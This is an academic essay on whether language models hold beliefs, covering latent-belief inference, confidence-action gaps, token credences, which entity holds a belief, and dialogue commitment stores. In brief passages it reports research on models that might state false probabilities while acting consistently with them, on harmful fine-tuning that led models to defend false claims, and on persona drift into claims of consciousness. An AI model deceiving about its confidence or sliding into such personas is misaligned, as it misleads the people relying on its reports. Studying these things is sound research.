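Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model reads a patient's profile from a US national health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it reads the transcript of a game up to a certain turn, as a non-werewolf player would see it, and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the scientific cases, it reads the materials for a survey experiment with two conditions, and the unknown is whether the average outcome is higher in condition A.

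They put 16 questions about every case to each of nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For a kidney patient, the questions were of these kinds:

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | What is the probability that this patient has the disease? |
| Probability on a five-point scale | 2 | Is it very unlikely, somewhat unlikely, and so on? |
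| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient have a screening test? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

The last three kinds match, so a model that maximised expected points would give the same answer to all three. A bet that gains r points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning exceeds 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used r values of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

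They then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. This is the latent belief. For each yes-or-no decision, it determines the probability of a yes:

logit Pr(yes) = a + b·logit(z),

where logit(x) means ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. The number a is the model's general inclination to say yes to that question, and b, which must be positive, is how strongly its answer depends on z. Each question has its own a and b, which are the same for every patient. Each patient has their own z, which is the same for every question. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −a/b, so this gives its threshold for that question.

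They treated the stated probability as a noisy reading of z, the model's latent belief. A model with a z of 0.7 might write "65%" on one run and "75%" on another, averaging 70%.

The test is informative only if the formula is this simple. If answers could depend on z in any way, the digits of a single number could encode every answer, and some value of z would fit any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's formula requires a yes to become steadily more likely as z rises.

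They estimated a and b for every question on one set of cases. Then, for each new case, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and predicted the rest. In one version, they predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability judgements, and in another they did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. The chance of a yes rose only gently with z in these models and more sharply in the most capable ones.

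In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder left out one way of framing the decision, one whole domain, or both when they estimated the formula. For example, they might use kidney patients and survey experiments to estimate how a model's decisions depend on z, then predict its votes in Werewolf. Predictions for the most capable models remained highly accurate, while those for weaker models became considerably less accurate. Superficial regularities might be enough to predict a familiar kind of choice, but those in medical answers are unlikely to predict votes in a party game.

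Adding a second hidden number, which might have captured another influence on the answers such as general caution, made no detectable difference to the predictions. Neither did replacing the straight line in the formula with a curve.

However, every prompt told the model to reason before it answered. A capable model may estimate the probability afresh each time and then apply the rule in the question. In that case, z would describe an estimate that the model repeatedly reaches rather than one it stores. This matters to someone looking for a lasting state inside the model, but it makes little difference to an interpretationist, since the belief predicts the model's behaviour either way.

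### Refusing a good bet

An invented example shows how a model can have a coherent belief and still turn down a bet that its belief makes attractive. Suppose that a model's latent belief that Dana is the werewolf is z = 0.6, and that a = −1.2 and b = 2 for a bet that gains two points or loses one. Since logit(0.6) is about 0.41,

logit Pr(accept) = −1.2 + 2 × 0.41 ≈ −0.39,

which gives a 40% chance of accepting. The model usually refuses, although the bet is worth 0.8 points on average. Its threshold is the value of z at which logit(z) = 0.6, or about 0.65. The payoffs imply a threshold of one third.

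Still, the model's choices follow its belief closely. It would accept the same bet 5% of the time at z = 0.3 and 83% of the time at z = 0.8. Its belief is coherent, and only its threshold is wrong. A second invented model, with a = −0.12 and b = 0.2, also has a threshold of 0.65, but it accepts 36% of the time at z = 0.1 and only 58% of the time at z = 0.9. Knowing its latent belief would hardly help anyone predict its choices. Both models refuse the bet on Dana more often than not, so an observer who only counted refused bets might judge them equally irrational.

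Smolin and Wilder found displaced thresholds in the weaker models. The displacement also depended on the wording. These models often needed a higher z to say yes when the question was about a bet than when it stated the same payoffs in another form. Such differences, which psychologists call *framing effects*, largely disappeared in the strongest model. Risk aversion could explain the reluctance to bet, so Smolin and Wilder don't call it irrational.

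The identification problem remains because the model's stated probabilities set the scale on which z is measured. Suppose the first invented model actually treated Dana as only 29% likely to be the werewolf, followed the payoffs correctly, and exaggerated its odds by the same factor whenever someone asked for a number. It would give the same answers, but the distortion would be in its statements rather than its decisions.

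Comparing framings can partly settle which reading is right. If exaggerated statements were the only problem, the threshold would appear to shift equally in every framing, because the same exaggerated numbers set the scale for all of them. A model that needs 65% to accept a bet but only 33% to follow an equivalent written rule must be treating the two decisions differently. Weaker models showed such differences, so exaggerated statements can't be their only problem. A shift common to all three framings would remain ambiguous.

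### A stated probability as a measurement

Asking 16 questions about every case is laborious, so Smolin and Wilder checked how well an observer could do with just one, the request for a probability as a number. They compared how far each method improved on guessing:

(C₁ − 0.5)/(C₁₅ − 0.5),

where C₁ is the concordance when z comes from the stated number alone and C₁₅ is the concordance when it comes from all the answers except the one to be predicted. If the full set scored 0.90 and the number alone scored 0.87, for instance, the number would recover 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive performance. For the best models, the actual figure was over 90%. For weak models, the stated number was a much poorer summary.

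This result supports relying on first-order statements as evidence of a model's beliefs. The question was about a patient, a player or an experiment, and the model could answer by thinking about that subject, as in Evans's account of how people report beliefs. The result doesn't support relying on self-reports in general. A model can give a number for Dana's guilt that predicts its votes and still be wrong about why it suspects her or how easily it would back down. Similarly, Freedman and Toni (2026) found in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* that models behaved as if they prioritised certain attributes of the options, but had only limited ability to say which attributes drove their decisions.

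Agreement between a model's stated probability and its choices doesn't show that the probability is accurate. A model could report a probability of 70% and act on it when the true frequency is 40%. In experiments that let models decline to answer, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concluded that stated confidence follows how committed a model is to its answer more closely than whether the answer is right. ("Commitment" here doesn't have its dialogue sense.) Such confidence could be a good guide to what the model will do even though it would be a poor guide to the facts.

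In a stricter test of stated probabilities, Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the models' choices contained information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities did not. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and 15% for Llama.

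Noise alone could produce this result, so it doesn't establish that the models know more than they say. A model might say "20%" for two patients when its underlying degrees of belief are 15% and 25%, and screen only the second. Its decisions would then give information about who is ill that its statements don't, even though it had hidden nothing. Smolin and Wilder repeated the test using the latent belief inferred from all 16 answers, which should contain less noise than any one statement. For highly capable models, the remaining discrepancy was small, at under 5% on Smolin and Wilder's relative measure. The noise explanation predicts this, but the comparison slightly favours that explanation because the decision being tested had already helped to determine the latent belief.

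Yamin and colleagues also tested whether stated probabilities guide choices at all. As the stated probability of disease rises, a model's choices should shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. They searched for any set of payoffs that would make the shift consistent, rather than assuming which actions were more valuable. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same as the probability rose, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

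Both tests are necessary. A program that picked its actions and its probabilities at random would pass the first, because its actions would contain no information about anybody's health. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both, its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. "Roughly rational" covers agents that make random mistakes or lean towards a default action. The researchers describe passing as closer to failing to refute the stated belief than to proving it. A sophisticated enough liar could state a false probability, act consistently with it and pass.

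### Choices that contradict the stated belief

Other experiments found much larger conflicts between statements and choices. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on forecasting questions that had opened after the models' training data ended. They gave each model an imaginary sum of money, showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. They then checked whether the model bet on the side that should profit if its own probability was right. No model did so more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. The models mostly chose the same side when the researchers changed the goal from maximising expected money to a more cautious one, so the bets weren't random.

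A market price is evidence, so a sensible model might move its estimate towards the price before betting. This could explain bets that are too small, but not bets on the wrong side. A model that starts at 80%, sees a price of 60% and settles on 70% should still bet that the event will happen.

A simple confusion about betting better explains some of the mistakes. When a model gives an event a 90% chance and the market gives it 95%, the profitable bet is against the event, but a careless bettor backs the outcome it expects. Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could bet on a fair coin, and nearly all of them chose the right side. But the two sides of a fair coin are equally likely, so this check couldn't show whether a model tends to back the likelier outcome regardless of price.

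Pal and colleagues' second task avoids this problem. The models answered trivia questions and were allowed to use a search tool, which the prompt described as reliable, only if they were unsure. The researchers checked only whether models searched more often when they were less confident, so they didn't have to assume a correct cut-off for being unsure. The models generally did, but the relationship was moderate, and close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence.

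Pal and colleagues suspect two causes. Their measures of confidence may be poor, or the models may have no fixed confidence that they rely on when they act. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that capability also matters, and their strongest models are considerably newer than those Pal and colleagues tested. Pal and colleagues' own data offer some support for this, since models that performed better on a task also tended to act more consistently. How well a model's confidence matched its accuracy was only weakly related to how consistently it acted on that confidence, with an average correlation of 0.17.

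Payoffs can also fail to influence whether a model answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often give useful estimates of their confidence but keep answering when mistakes are heavily penalised. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost nine and declining scored zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. The models scored far worse than they would have if they had used their stated confidence to decide when to decline. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, the latent belief may be accurate while a, the general inclination to answer, does not change with the payoffs.

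All these experiments state the payoffs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* tries to infer them along with the beliefs. Its agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, moves around a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes estimate where the agent takes itself to be. The researchers estimate what it wants by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for scores that would explain an agent's moves as attempts to reach higher-scoring states. They define the belief-action gap as

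R = (expected score of the best move) − (expected score of the move it made),

where both averages are over the states the probes consider possible. The gap averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced the agent to move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Reasoning therefore seems to bring the agent's moves closer to its beliefs, although the probes' estimates of its location became less precise.

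The identification problem makes these figures hard to interpret. The inferred scores predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Much of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the agent wants. The researchers also inferred the scores from the agent's true position, so the method could attribute a bad move to strange preferences when the agent was actually mistaken about where it was. Three failures that the researchers chose as illustrations are easier to interpret. The agent chose to move into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the wall blocked its way. It had the relevant information and gained nothing from the move, but three examples can't show how often this happens.

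In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) tested how well motives and "belief systems" can be inferred from behaviour. They had Llama 3.1 8B play characters with one of four motives, such as wealth or safety, and one of nine belief systems, which were moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good". Other programs, trained to identify both from the characters' behaviour, identified 98–100% of the motives but at best 34% of the belief systems, where guessing would get 11%. This difference may not apply to degrees of belief about facts, which the study didn't test. Llama also didn't always play the moral outlooks convincingly. Its "chaotic evil" character once reported a prison warden's abuses to the authorities.

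The study still shows why the choice of situations matters. Seeking wealth leads to distinctive behaviour, but an agent may help a stranger out of kindness, in the hope of a favour or as part of a strategy. Observers can distinguish two states of mind only in situations where those states lead to different actions, which is why Smolin and Wilder varied the odds. If a model accepts a bet worth taking only at a 5% chance or higher, but refuses one that needs at least 33%, we learn much more than we would from its answer to one question about screening.

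### Whether the numbers behave like probabilities

A model can act on its stated probabilities even if they break the rules of probability. Yamin and colleagues tested models on the rule that an overall probability must be the weighted average of the subgroups' probabilities. If half of a group of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 30% risk and non-smokers 10%, it should give the group 20%. The models usually broke the rule by much more than a statistical program trained on the true frequencies did. Models that did well on the tests of their choices didn't necessarily do well on this one.

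*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models' probabilities were often incoherent when elicited in separate conversations. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue, but this is weaker evidence of coherence because their earlier answers were in the context.

The rules also cover how beliefs should change. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model gives Dana a 20% chance of being the werewolf, or odds of 1 to 4, and then catches her in a lie that werewolves tell three times as often as villagers. The new odds should be 3 to 4, a chance of about 43%. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from this rule. Models made nearly Bayesian updates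 with some methods of taking in evidence, but seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb with others.

The rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities are inaccurate. If a model is wrong about how much more often werewolves lie, a correct calculation will turn that mistake into a wrong conclusion, while a cruder method might happen to compensate for it. A model can therefore perform better by violating Bayes' theorem. This complicates the interpretationist's assumption of rationality, because the beliefs that make a model's reasoning look most coherent may not be the ones that explain its success.

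A model can also learn something without using it. *BayesBench* (Samanta et al., 2026) gave seven models evidence over several turns. Larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity, but this didn't reliably make them better at predicting the outcomes that depended on it. Similarly, a model playing Werewolf might correctly become more confident that Dana is the werewolf but no more confident that she will attack someone that night.

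Such failures don't show that a model has no beliefs. People break the same rules, and *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' errors resembled human ones. But these failures do limit what an observer can infer. Someone who knows a model's current degree of belief can't simply apply Bayes' theorem to work out what it will believe after reading new evidence.

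### What the latent belief leaves out

Every question in Smolin and Wilder's study had two possible answers. If one of seven suspects were the werewolf, an observer would need a probability for each suspect, and the probabilities would have to add up to one. Many beliefs, such as a model's view of why a war began, can't be reduced to probabilities, although an observer could turn parts of such a view into yes-or-no questions.

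The study also used single decisions with no later consequences. In the Werewolf cases, the models read transcripts of other models' games, and the prompt stated that the question wasn't necessarily about their next move. The results therefore show that a model's separate judgements about a game agree with each other, but not that its own play would follow them over many turns. Long games may be a harder test. In a board game with hidden information, *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that a model's rate of illegal moves rose from 1.2% to 4.5% and then 20% as the games got longer. It also confirmed a predicted gap between belief and action. Even for a single decision, the latent belief can vary with the reasoning the model has just written.

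Smolin and Wilder state that their method concerns prediction. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The latent belief is a number that summarises a model's outputs, and they do not claim that any part of the network contains it.

### Credence from token probabilities

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a rival measure that starts inside the model. They take a model's *credence*, or degree of belief, directly from the probabilities it assigns to the next token, through a principle they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Pal and colleagues used a simple measure of this general kind. They showed a model a question and an answer, asked if the answer was correct, and computed

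P(yes)/(P(yes) + P(no)).

If "yes" had a probability of 0.54 and "no" had 0.06, with the rest spread over other words, the credence would be 0.54/0.60, or 90%. The observer doesn't need bets, payoffs or repeated sampling, and the model doesn't have to state its uncertainty.

Measuring a model's belief by its probability of answering "yes" may not avoid the identification problem, because answering is also behaviour. The probability can reflect both a belief and a tendency to respond in a certain way. A person who thinks rain is 70% likely may answer "yes" every time someone asks whether it will rain, so her probability of saying yes is close to 100% though her degree of belief is 70%. A model may also have a high probability of "yes" because developers trained it to be agreeable.

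In Pal and colleagues' experiments, token probabilities and stated probabilities measured different things. Token probabilities were far worse estimates of whether a model was right, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.13 for stated probabilities. But they agreed slightly better with the model's actions, with an average consistency score of 0.47, compared with 0.36. That small advantage may not be real, because the two consistency averages cover different sets of tasks.

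Hofweber and colleagues also argue that only some models have credences, because only some have beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false. It is a mistake to believe falsely that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, but not to imagine it. The standard for the states of a network trained only to predict text is how well they predict it, so a false picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better. On this view, such a network has no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate model of the world. When developers then reward truthful answers, truth becomes a further standard for the network's states, and they can become beliefs.

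This argument makes belief depend on a model's training history. If developers produced one network by rewarding truthfulness and reached identical weights in another by accident, only the first might have beliefs. An interpretationist would attribute the same beliefs to both. It also isn't obvious that human ratings give a model's states truth as an aim, since raters can reward only what seems true to them, and they reward helpfulness and elegance too.

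Hofweber and colleagues use the distinction to decide when incoherence is a fault. A toaster isn't irrational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it, and they argue that the same is true of a network that only predicts text. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested networks of this kind, from five families, and found that the credences of larger and more capable ones were more consistent with Bayes' theorem. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, the norm doesn't apply to any of these networks, even though the larger and more capable ones come closer to satisfying it. Coherent credences would then be weak evidence of belief, since a network could acquire them just by learning to predict what people write.

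Credences from token probabilities can also change when the model receives no new evidence. A coherent believer in that position shouldn't be able to predict which way her opinion will move. *From Drift to Coherence* had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view, and calculated the exact probability of each option each time. The probabilities drifted during the early answers, though the models had seen nothing new except their own replies. A credence measured at the start of a conversation may therefore differ from one measured several answers later.

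## What holds the belief: the weights, the conversation or the character

Suppose a clinic's model tells one patient that the clinic is closed on Fridays and tells another that it is open. If a single believer gave both answers, it contradicted itself, and an observer has reason to doubt that it believes either. But if each conversation has its own believer, neither has contradicted itself, just as two receptionists who have read different notices can disagree without either being inconsistent. An observer therefore has to decide what the believer is before using the two transcripts as evidence for or against belief.

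A language model's beliefs might belong to the trained weights, which are the same in every conversation. They might instead belong to the instance, which is the weights together with the text in one context window, or to the character that the replies portray, such as a helpful assistant or Aristotle. The character can change halfway through a conversation, and the same character can appear in different conversations.

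The case for the weights is that training instils much of what a model knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and every conversation can draw on that knowledge. But Chalmers denies that the weights are what people talk to, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his reasons. A model in this sense is an abstract function, which might never be run. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs would predict what it does. These are good reasons not to credit the weights with a view about Dana, which depends on the transcript of one game. They are weaker reasons not to credit the weights with a belief about the capital of France, which a model will name correctly in almost any conversation where it isn't playing a part.

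### The case for the conversation

Chalmers looks for a single system that processes the user's messages, produces the replies and lasts through the conversation. Its quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires should be coherent and match the ones it appears to have. A particular computer doesn't qualify, since a provider may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, and each machine handles many conversations at once. An instance fits better because it is the model running on one conversation, whichever machines it runs on.

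However, switching models partway through a conversation, as some versions of GPT-5 do, ends one instance and starts another. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a sequence of instances in which each takes over the conversation's text from the one before. The announcement of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture* mentions parallels with *Severance*, a television series in which surgery gives office workers separate memories for work and home. Each body then has two streams of memory, much as one set of weights has many conversations.

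The mechanics of conversations matter for belief because they determine what can carry over from one reply to the next, although Congdon complains that this approach concentrates on them and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like. As a model processes each token, its attention heads store numbers that they can draw on at later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that at token 101, Llama 3 70B has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions. Some of these links carry plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it represented "rabbit" before starting the line and then wrote the line to end with that word.

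If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the plan, and it might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that changing the model creates a new mind, so they favour the instance over the thread. But if the same model resumes on another machine, it can reconstruct almost exactly the same internal states from the transcript. They also use these links between internal states to answer the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting mind.

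Their argument against the thread as the holder of the belief should persuade a representationalist, since the second model has different internal states. An interpretationist has less reason to accept it. If the second model reads the transcript and defends the accusation against Dana just as the first would have, the same beliefs predict the behaviour of both models.

### The case for the character

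Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a dialogue system as a simulator that can play an endless variety of characters. A character can appear to have beliefs if the system plays it convincingly, but they hold that the simulator has none of its own. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might say that France are the champions. A person who said this would sincerely believe it, but Shanahan and colleagues say the model is playing a knowledgeable assistant from the standpoint of 2018. A model that sincerely believed France were the champions would give the same answer, so the example doesn't show that their description is right.

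Their account concerns models that developers have not yet trained to be assistants. Beckmann and Butlin argue that this training favours one character heavily enough to make it more than a temporary role. In their terms, a model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona, because a *persona* is a stable, recurring pattern of behaviour that an observer can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits.

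Their evidence includes work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles. The resulting activations differed mainly in how far the model had moved from its usual assistant character towards roles such as ghosts and demons. When a user in one conversation pressed a model to reflect on its own experience, the model moved steadily away from the assistant character and began to claim that it was conscious.

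Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen3 32B a conversation of this kind and altered only the numbers its attention heads had stored from its own earlier replies, shifting them towards the assistant. When asked "Who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the altered one always called itself a "language model", although the text of the conversation was the same. The experiment is preliminary and covers one model, but it suggests that a character depends partly on internal states that persist through a conversation.

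If personas matter this much, the believer could be the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. A conversation that drifted from assistant to ghost would then contain two believers in succession. But the ghost starts with access to everything the assistant had represented, which makes it look more like the same believer with a new personality. Alternatively, the believer could be whatever produces a given persona in all of a model's conversations, so that the same assistant is present in each of them. This requires personas to have natural boundaries, for which there is only partial evidence. If the assistant shaded gradually into other characters, it would be arbitrary to say which conversations it was in.

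### Branching a line of reasoning

Shanahan and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a model has settled on a choice. A user asks it to think of an object and then plays twenty questions. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. The user then regenerates that reply. If the model names a different object that also fits, it can't have been thinking of one object all along. They acknowledge that a model with a private place to write could record its choice at the start.

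Smolin and Wilder did something similar with degrees of belief. They took 30 cases from each of their three domains and asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about each case without requiring a number. They sampled five of these reasoning openings per case and asked for a probability five separate times from each opening, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

If an instance forms its own view as it reasons, answers that share an opening should resemble each other more than answers to the same case from different openings. The *intraclass correlation* measures this as

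ICC = V₁/(V₁ + V₂),

where V₁ is the variance between openings and V₂ is the variance among answers that share one. An ICC of 0 would mean that the opening made no difference, and an ICC of 1 would mean that it fixed the answer. The results were typically around 0.5, so the opening explained about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case.

An ICC of 0.5 doesn't measure how far the instances disagreed. Suppose the variance between openings and the variance among answers sharing an opening were both 100, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points each. Two answers to the same case would typically differ by about 14 points if they shared an opening and 20 if they didn't. If both variances were 1, the differences would be only 1.4 and 2 points, but the ICC would still be 0.5. The opening also leaves half the variance unexplained. The model reasoned again before each answer,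 which could have moved the answers further apart.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 openings per case and asked all 16 of their questions from each one. As in their main test, they predicted the decisions from the probability judgements and vice versa. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the evidence and the predicted answers came from the same opening. Evidence from a different opening was still usually useful. They conclude that instances of the same model tend to have similar beliefs, but that it is sometimes worth distinguishing between them.

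The success across openings is weaker evidence for beliefs in the weights than it appears. Like models' self-descriptions, it needs to be compared with results from other models, because any competent reader will think kidney disease is more likely in an elderly diabetic than in a healthy young adult. Researchers could also give one model's opening to another model. If the second model's answers clustered around the same view, much of the belief would be in the text, as the thread view suggests.

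### A model told to play a flat-Earther

Suppose a user tells a model to play a flat-Earther, and it argues that the horizon looks flat because the Earth is flat. The character believes this in the way Don Quixote believes the windmills are giants. Whether anything besides the character believes it depends on how much the role changes besides the model's words.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes what a model believes, using 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They used probes to measure whether Llama 3.3 70B represented claims from the character's era as true, such as the claim that an invisible aether carries light. With only a prompt describing the character, the model answered every question about its identity in character, but its representation of what was true changed little.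 The probes' truth readings fell less for false claims the character would have accepted than for similar ones the character would have rejected, so the model did represent the character's opinions in some form.

The researchers also trained models more deeply and tested whether the models would stand by a false claim. They put the claim into the model's side of the conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The probe scale runs from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one.

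| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in the probe reading | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training in the character's voice and worldview | 0.12 | 62% |
| Narrow harmful training that made the model broadly harmful | 0.28 | 56% |

The harmful model was tested on different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, the deeply trained characters defended most of their claims, even though the probe scored those claims well below the average true statement. A character can therefore defend a claim without much change in what the model represents as true.

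In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes. They designed a probe that recognised factual answers even when a prompt told the model to say the opposite of the truth. They then gave Gemma 3 27B conversations in which an AI claims to be conscious, or talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe's readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but its readings for questions on the topic of the conversation reversed, so it classified false answers as factual. This happened even when another model had written the conversation. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

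That last result may help reconcile the two studies. An instruction to play Darwin makes it obvious that the model is performing, while a long conversation in which it appears to have said strange things does not. If this difference matters, a one-sentence instruction would probably leave the model representing the Earth as round, but forty turns of earnest flat-Earth talk might change that. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The reversed readings also don't prove a change of belief, since the probe may be detecting which answer fits the role.

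An observer could learn more by asking the flat-Earther, as an aside, to plan a real flight from Sydney to Santiago. If the model gives the short route across the South Pacific, the instance is relying on a round Earth and only pretending to believe in a flat one. If it plans the trip on a flat map, the role is also affecting decisions outside the performance. In either case, the weights could still support a belief in a round Earth, because a new conversation without the instruction would probably start with that belief.

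### Two conversations with different evidence

Suppose that one patient shows the clinic's model a letter saying that the clinic will open on Fridays from next month, and another shows it a letter saying that the plan has been dropped. Each conversation ends with the conclusion its letter supports. The weights are the same in both, and neither conversation changes them, so neither conclusion is a belief held by the weights. They contribute a tendency to trust a letter from the clinic. If the believers are instances, there are two believers, and both are reasonable.

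If the believer is the assistant persona across all conversations, it believes both that the clinic will open on Fridays and that it won't. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar case and think the contradiction is less serious than it looks. They compare the conversations to branches from a common starting point. Beliefs can differ between branches because the experiences differ, just as a person's beliefs can change over time with new experiences. But a person who changes her mind can usually remember her old view and ask which was right. The assistant has no access to one conversation from within the other, so nothing prompts it to resolve the conflict. To predict what it will tell a patient, an observer still has to know which letter that patient showed it, so the persona view is no more useful for prediction here than the instance view.

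The choice of believer also affects whether a commitment in one conversation is evidence about the next. If the model defends a claim because of something in its weights, the claim should return in a new conversation, even with different wording. An instance's commitment ends with its conversation, but it is still indirect evidence about the next one because the same weights will produce the responses there. On the thread view, the commitment can continue if the new conversation includes the old transcript. A persona's commitment should return when the persona does, so the assistant's firmness about the shape of the Earth is evidence about what the assistant will say tomorrow, while the flat-Earther's firmness is mainly evidence about how the model will play flat-Earthers. The clinic's promise to open on Fridays comes from a letter, so a patient who starts a new conversation will have to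 show the model that letter again.

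## Commitments in dialogue and how they differ from beliefs

When a model playing Werewolf accuses another player, the group can ask for its reasons and object if it later contradicts itself, whether or not it believes the accusation. Commitments are much easier to observe than beliefs because the transcript shows what the model has claimed, accepted and taken back. It is harder to infer from that record what the model believes.

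### The commitment store

In the philosopher Charles Hamblin's formal models of dialogue, presented in *Fallacies* (1970), a speaker is committed to whatever she has gone on record as accepting. The rules of the dialogue determine which moves add statements to her commitment store and which remove them. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton asks whether a commitment is a state of mind or something others infer from what a person says and does in a conversation. He attributes the inference view to Hamblin and regards the state-of-mind view as a form of psychologism, which explains the rules of argument by facts about minds.

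Because the store is public, people can want to change it without changing anyone's mind. A detective who knows from security footage where a suspect was on Tuesday night may still ask him. She expects a lie, but she wants him to commit to a story that she can compare with the footage. His reply changes his store but neither person's beliefs. Beliefs can also change while the store stays the same, since a speaker who quietly stops believing a claim remains committed to it until she takes it back.

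How firmly a commitment binds depends on the kind of dialogue. Walton and Erik Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) studies when a speaker must stand by a commitment and when the rules let her retract it. It combines the strict dialogues of the logician Paul Lorenzen's school with Hamblin's more permissive ones. It also classifies types of dialogue, including the persuasion dialogue, in which people start with conflicting opinions and try to resolve the conflict by argument.

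Henry Prakken set out a formal system for persuasion dialogues in 2006. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, adapted it for debates between people and language models. It has six moves:

| Move | Effect on the speaker's store | Typical replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim p | Adds p | Ask why p, claim the opposite, concede p, question p |
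| Ask why p | None | Give reasons for p, retract p |
| Give q as a reason for p | Adds q | Ask why q, concede q, question q |
| Question p (ask for the other's view) | None | Claim p, claim the opposite, retract p |
| Concede p | Adds p | None |
| Retract p | Removes p | None |

Claiming p and conceding p both add p to the speaker's commitment store, but the other party can demand reasons only for a claim. A speaker who concedes p must still give it up if it conflicts with another commitment she wants to keep.

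### Six turns about Dana

Suppose a model is playing a villager and Ben, another player, questions its accusation. Four statements matter:

- A: Dana is a werewolf.
- B: Dana said nothing after the last killing.
- C: Only a werewolf would say nothing after a killing.
- D: Priya said nothing after the last killing.

| Turn | Move | The model's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model claims A | A |
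| 2 | Ben asks why A | A |
| 3 | The model gives B and C as its reasons | A, B, C |
| 4 | Ben claims D | A, B, C |
| 5 | The model concedes D | A, B, C, D |
| 6 | Ben objects that C and D make Priya a werewolf, and that the game has only one | A, B, C, D |

Ben's objection leaves the store unchanged, but it exposes a conflict. If there is only one werewolf, the four statements can't all be true. Retracting only A, the accusation, wouldn't resolve this, because B and C still imply that Dana is a werewolf while C and D imply that Priya is. Retracting only B wouldn't help either, since A, C and D also conflict. The model could retract both A and B and accuse Priya instead. To keep accusing Dana, it has to give up C or D, or deny that the game has only one werewolf.

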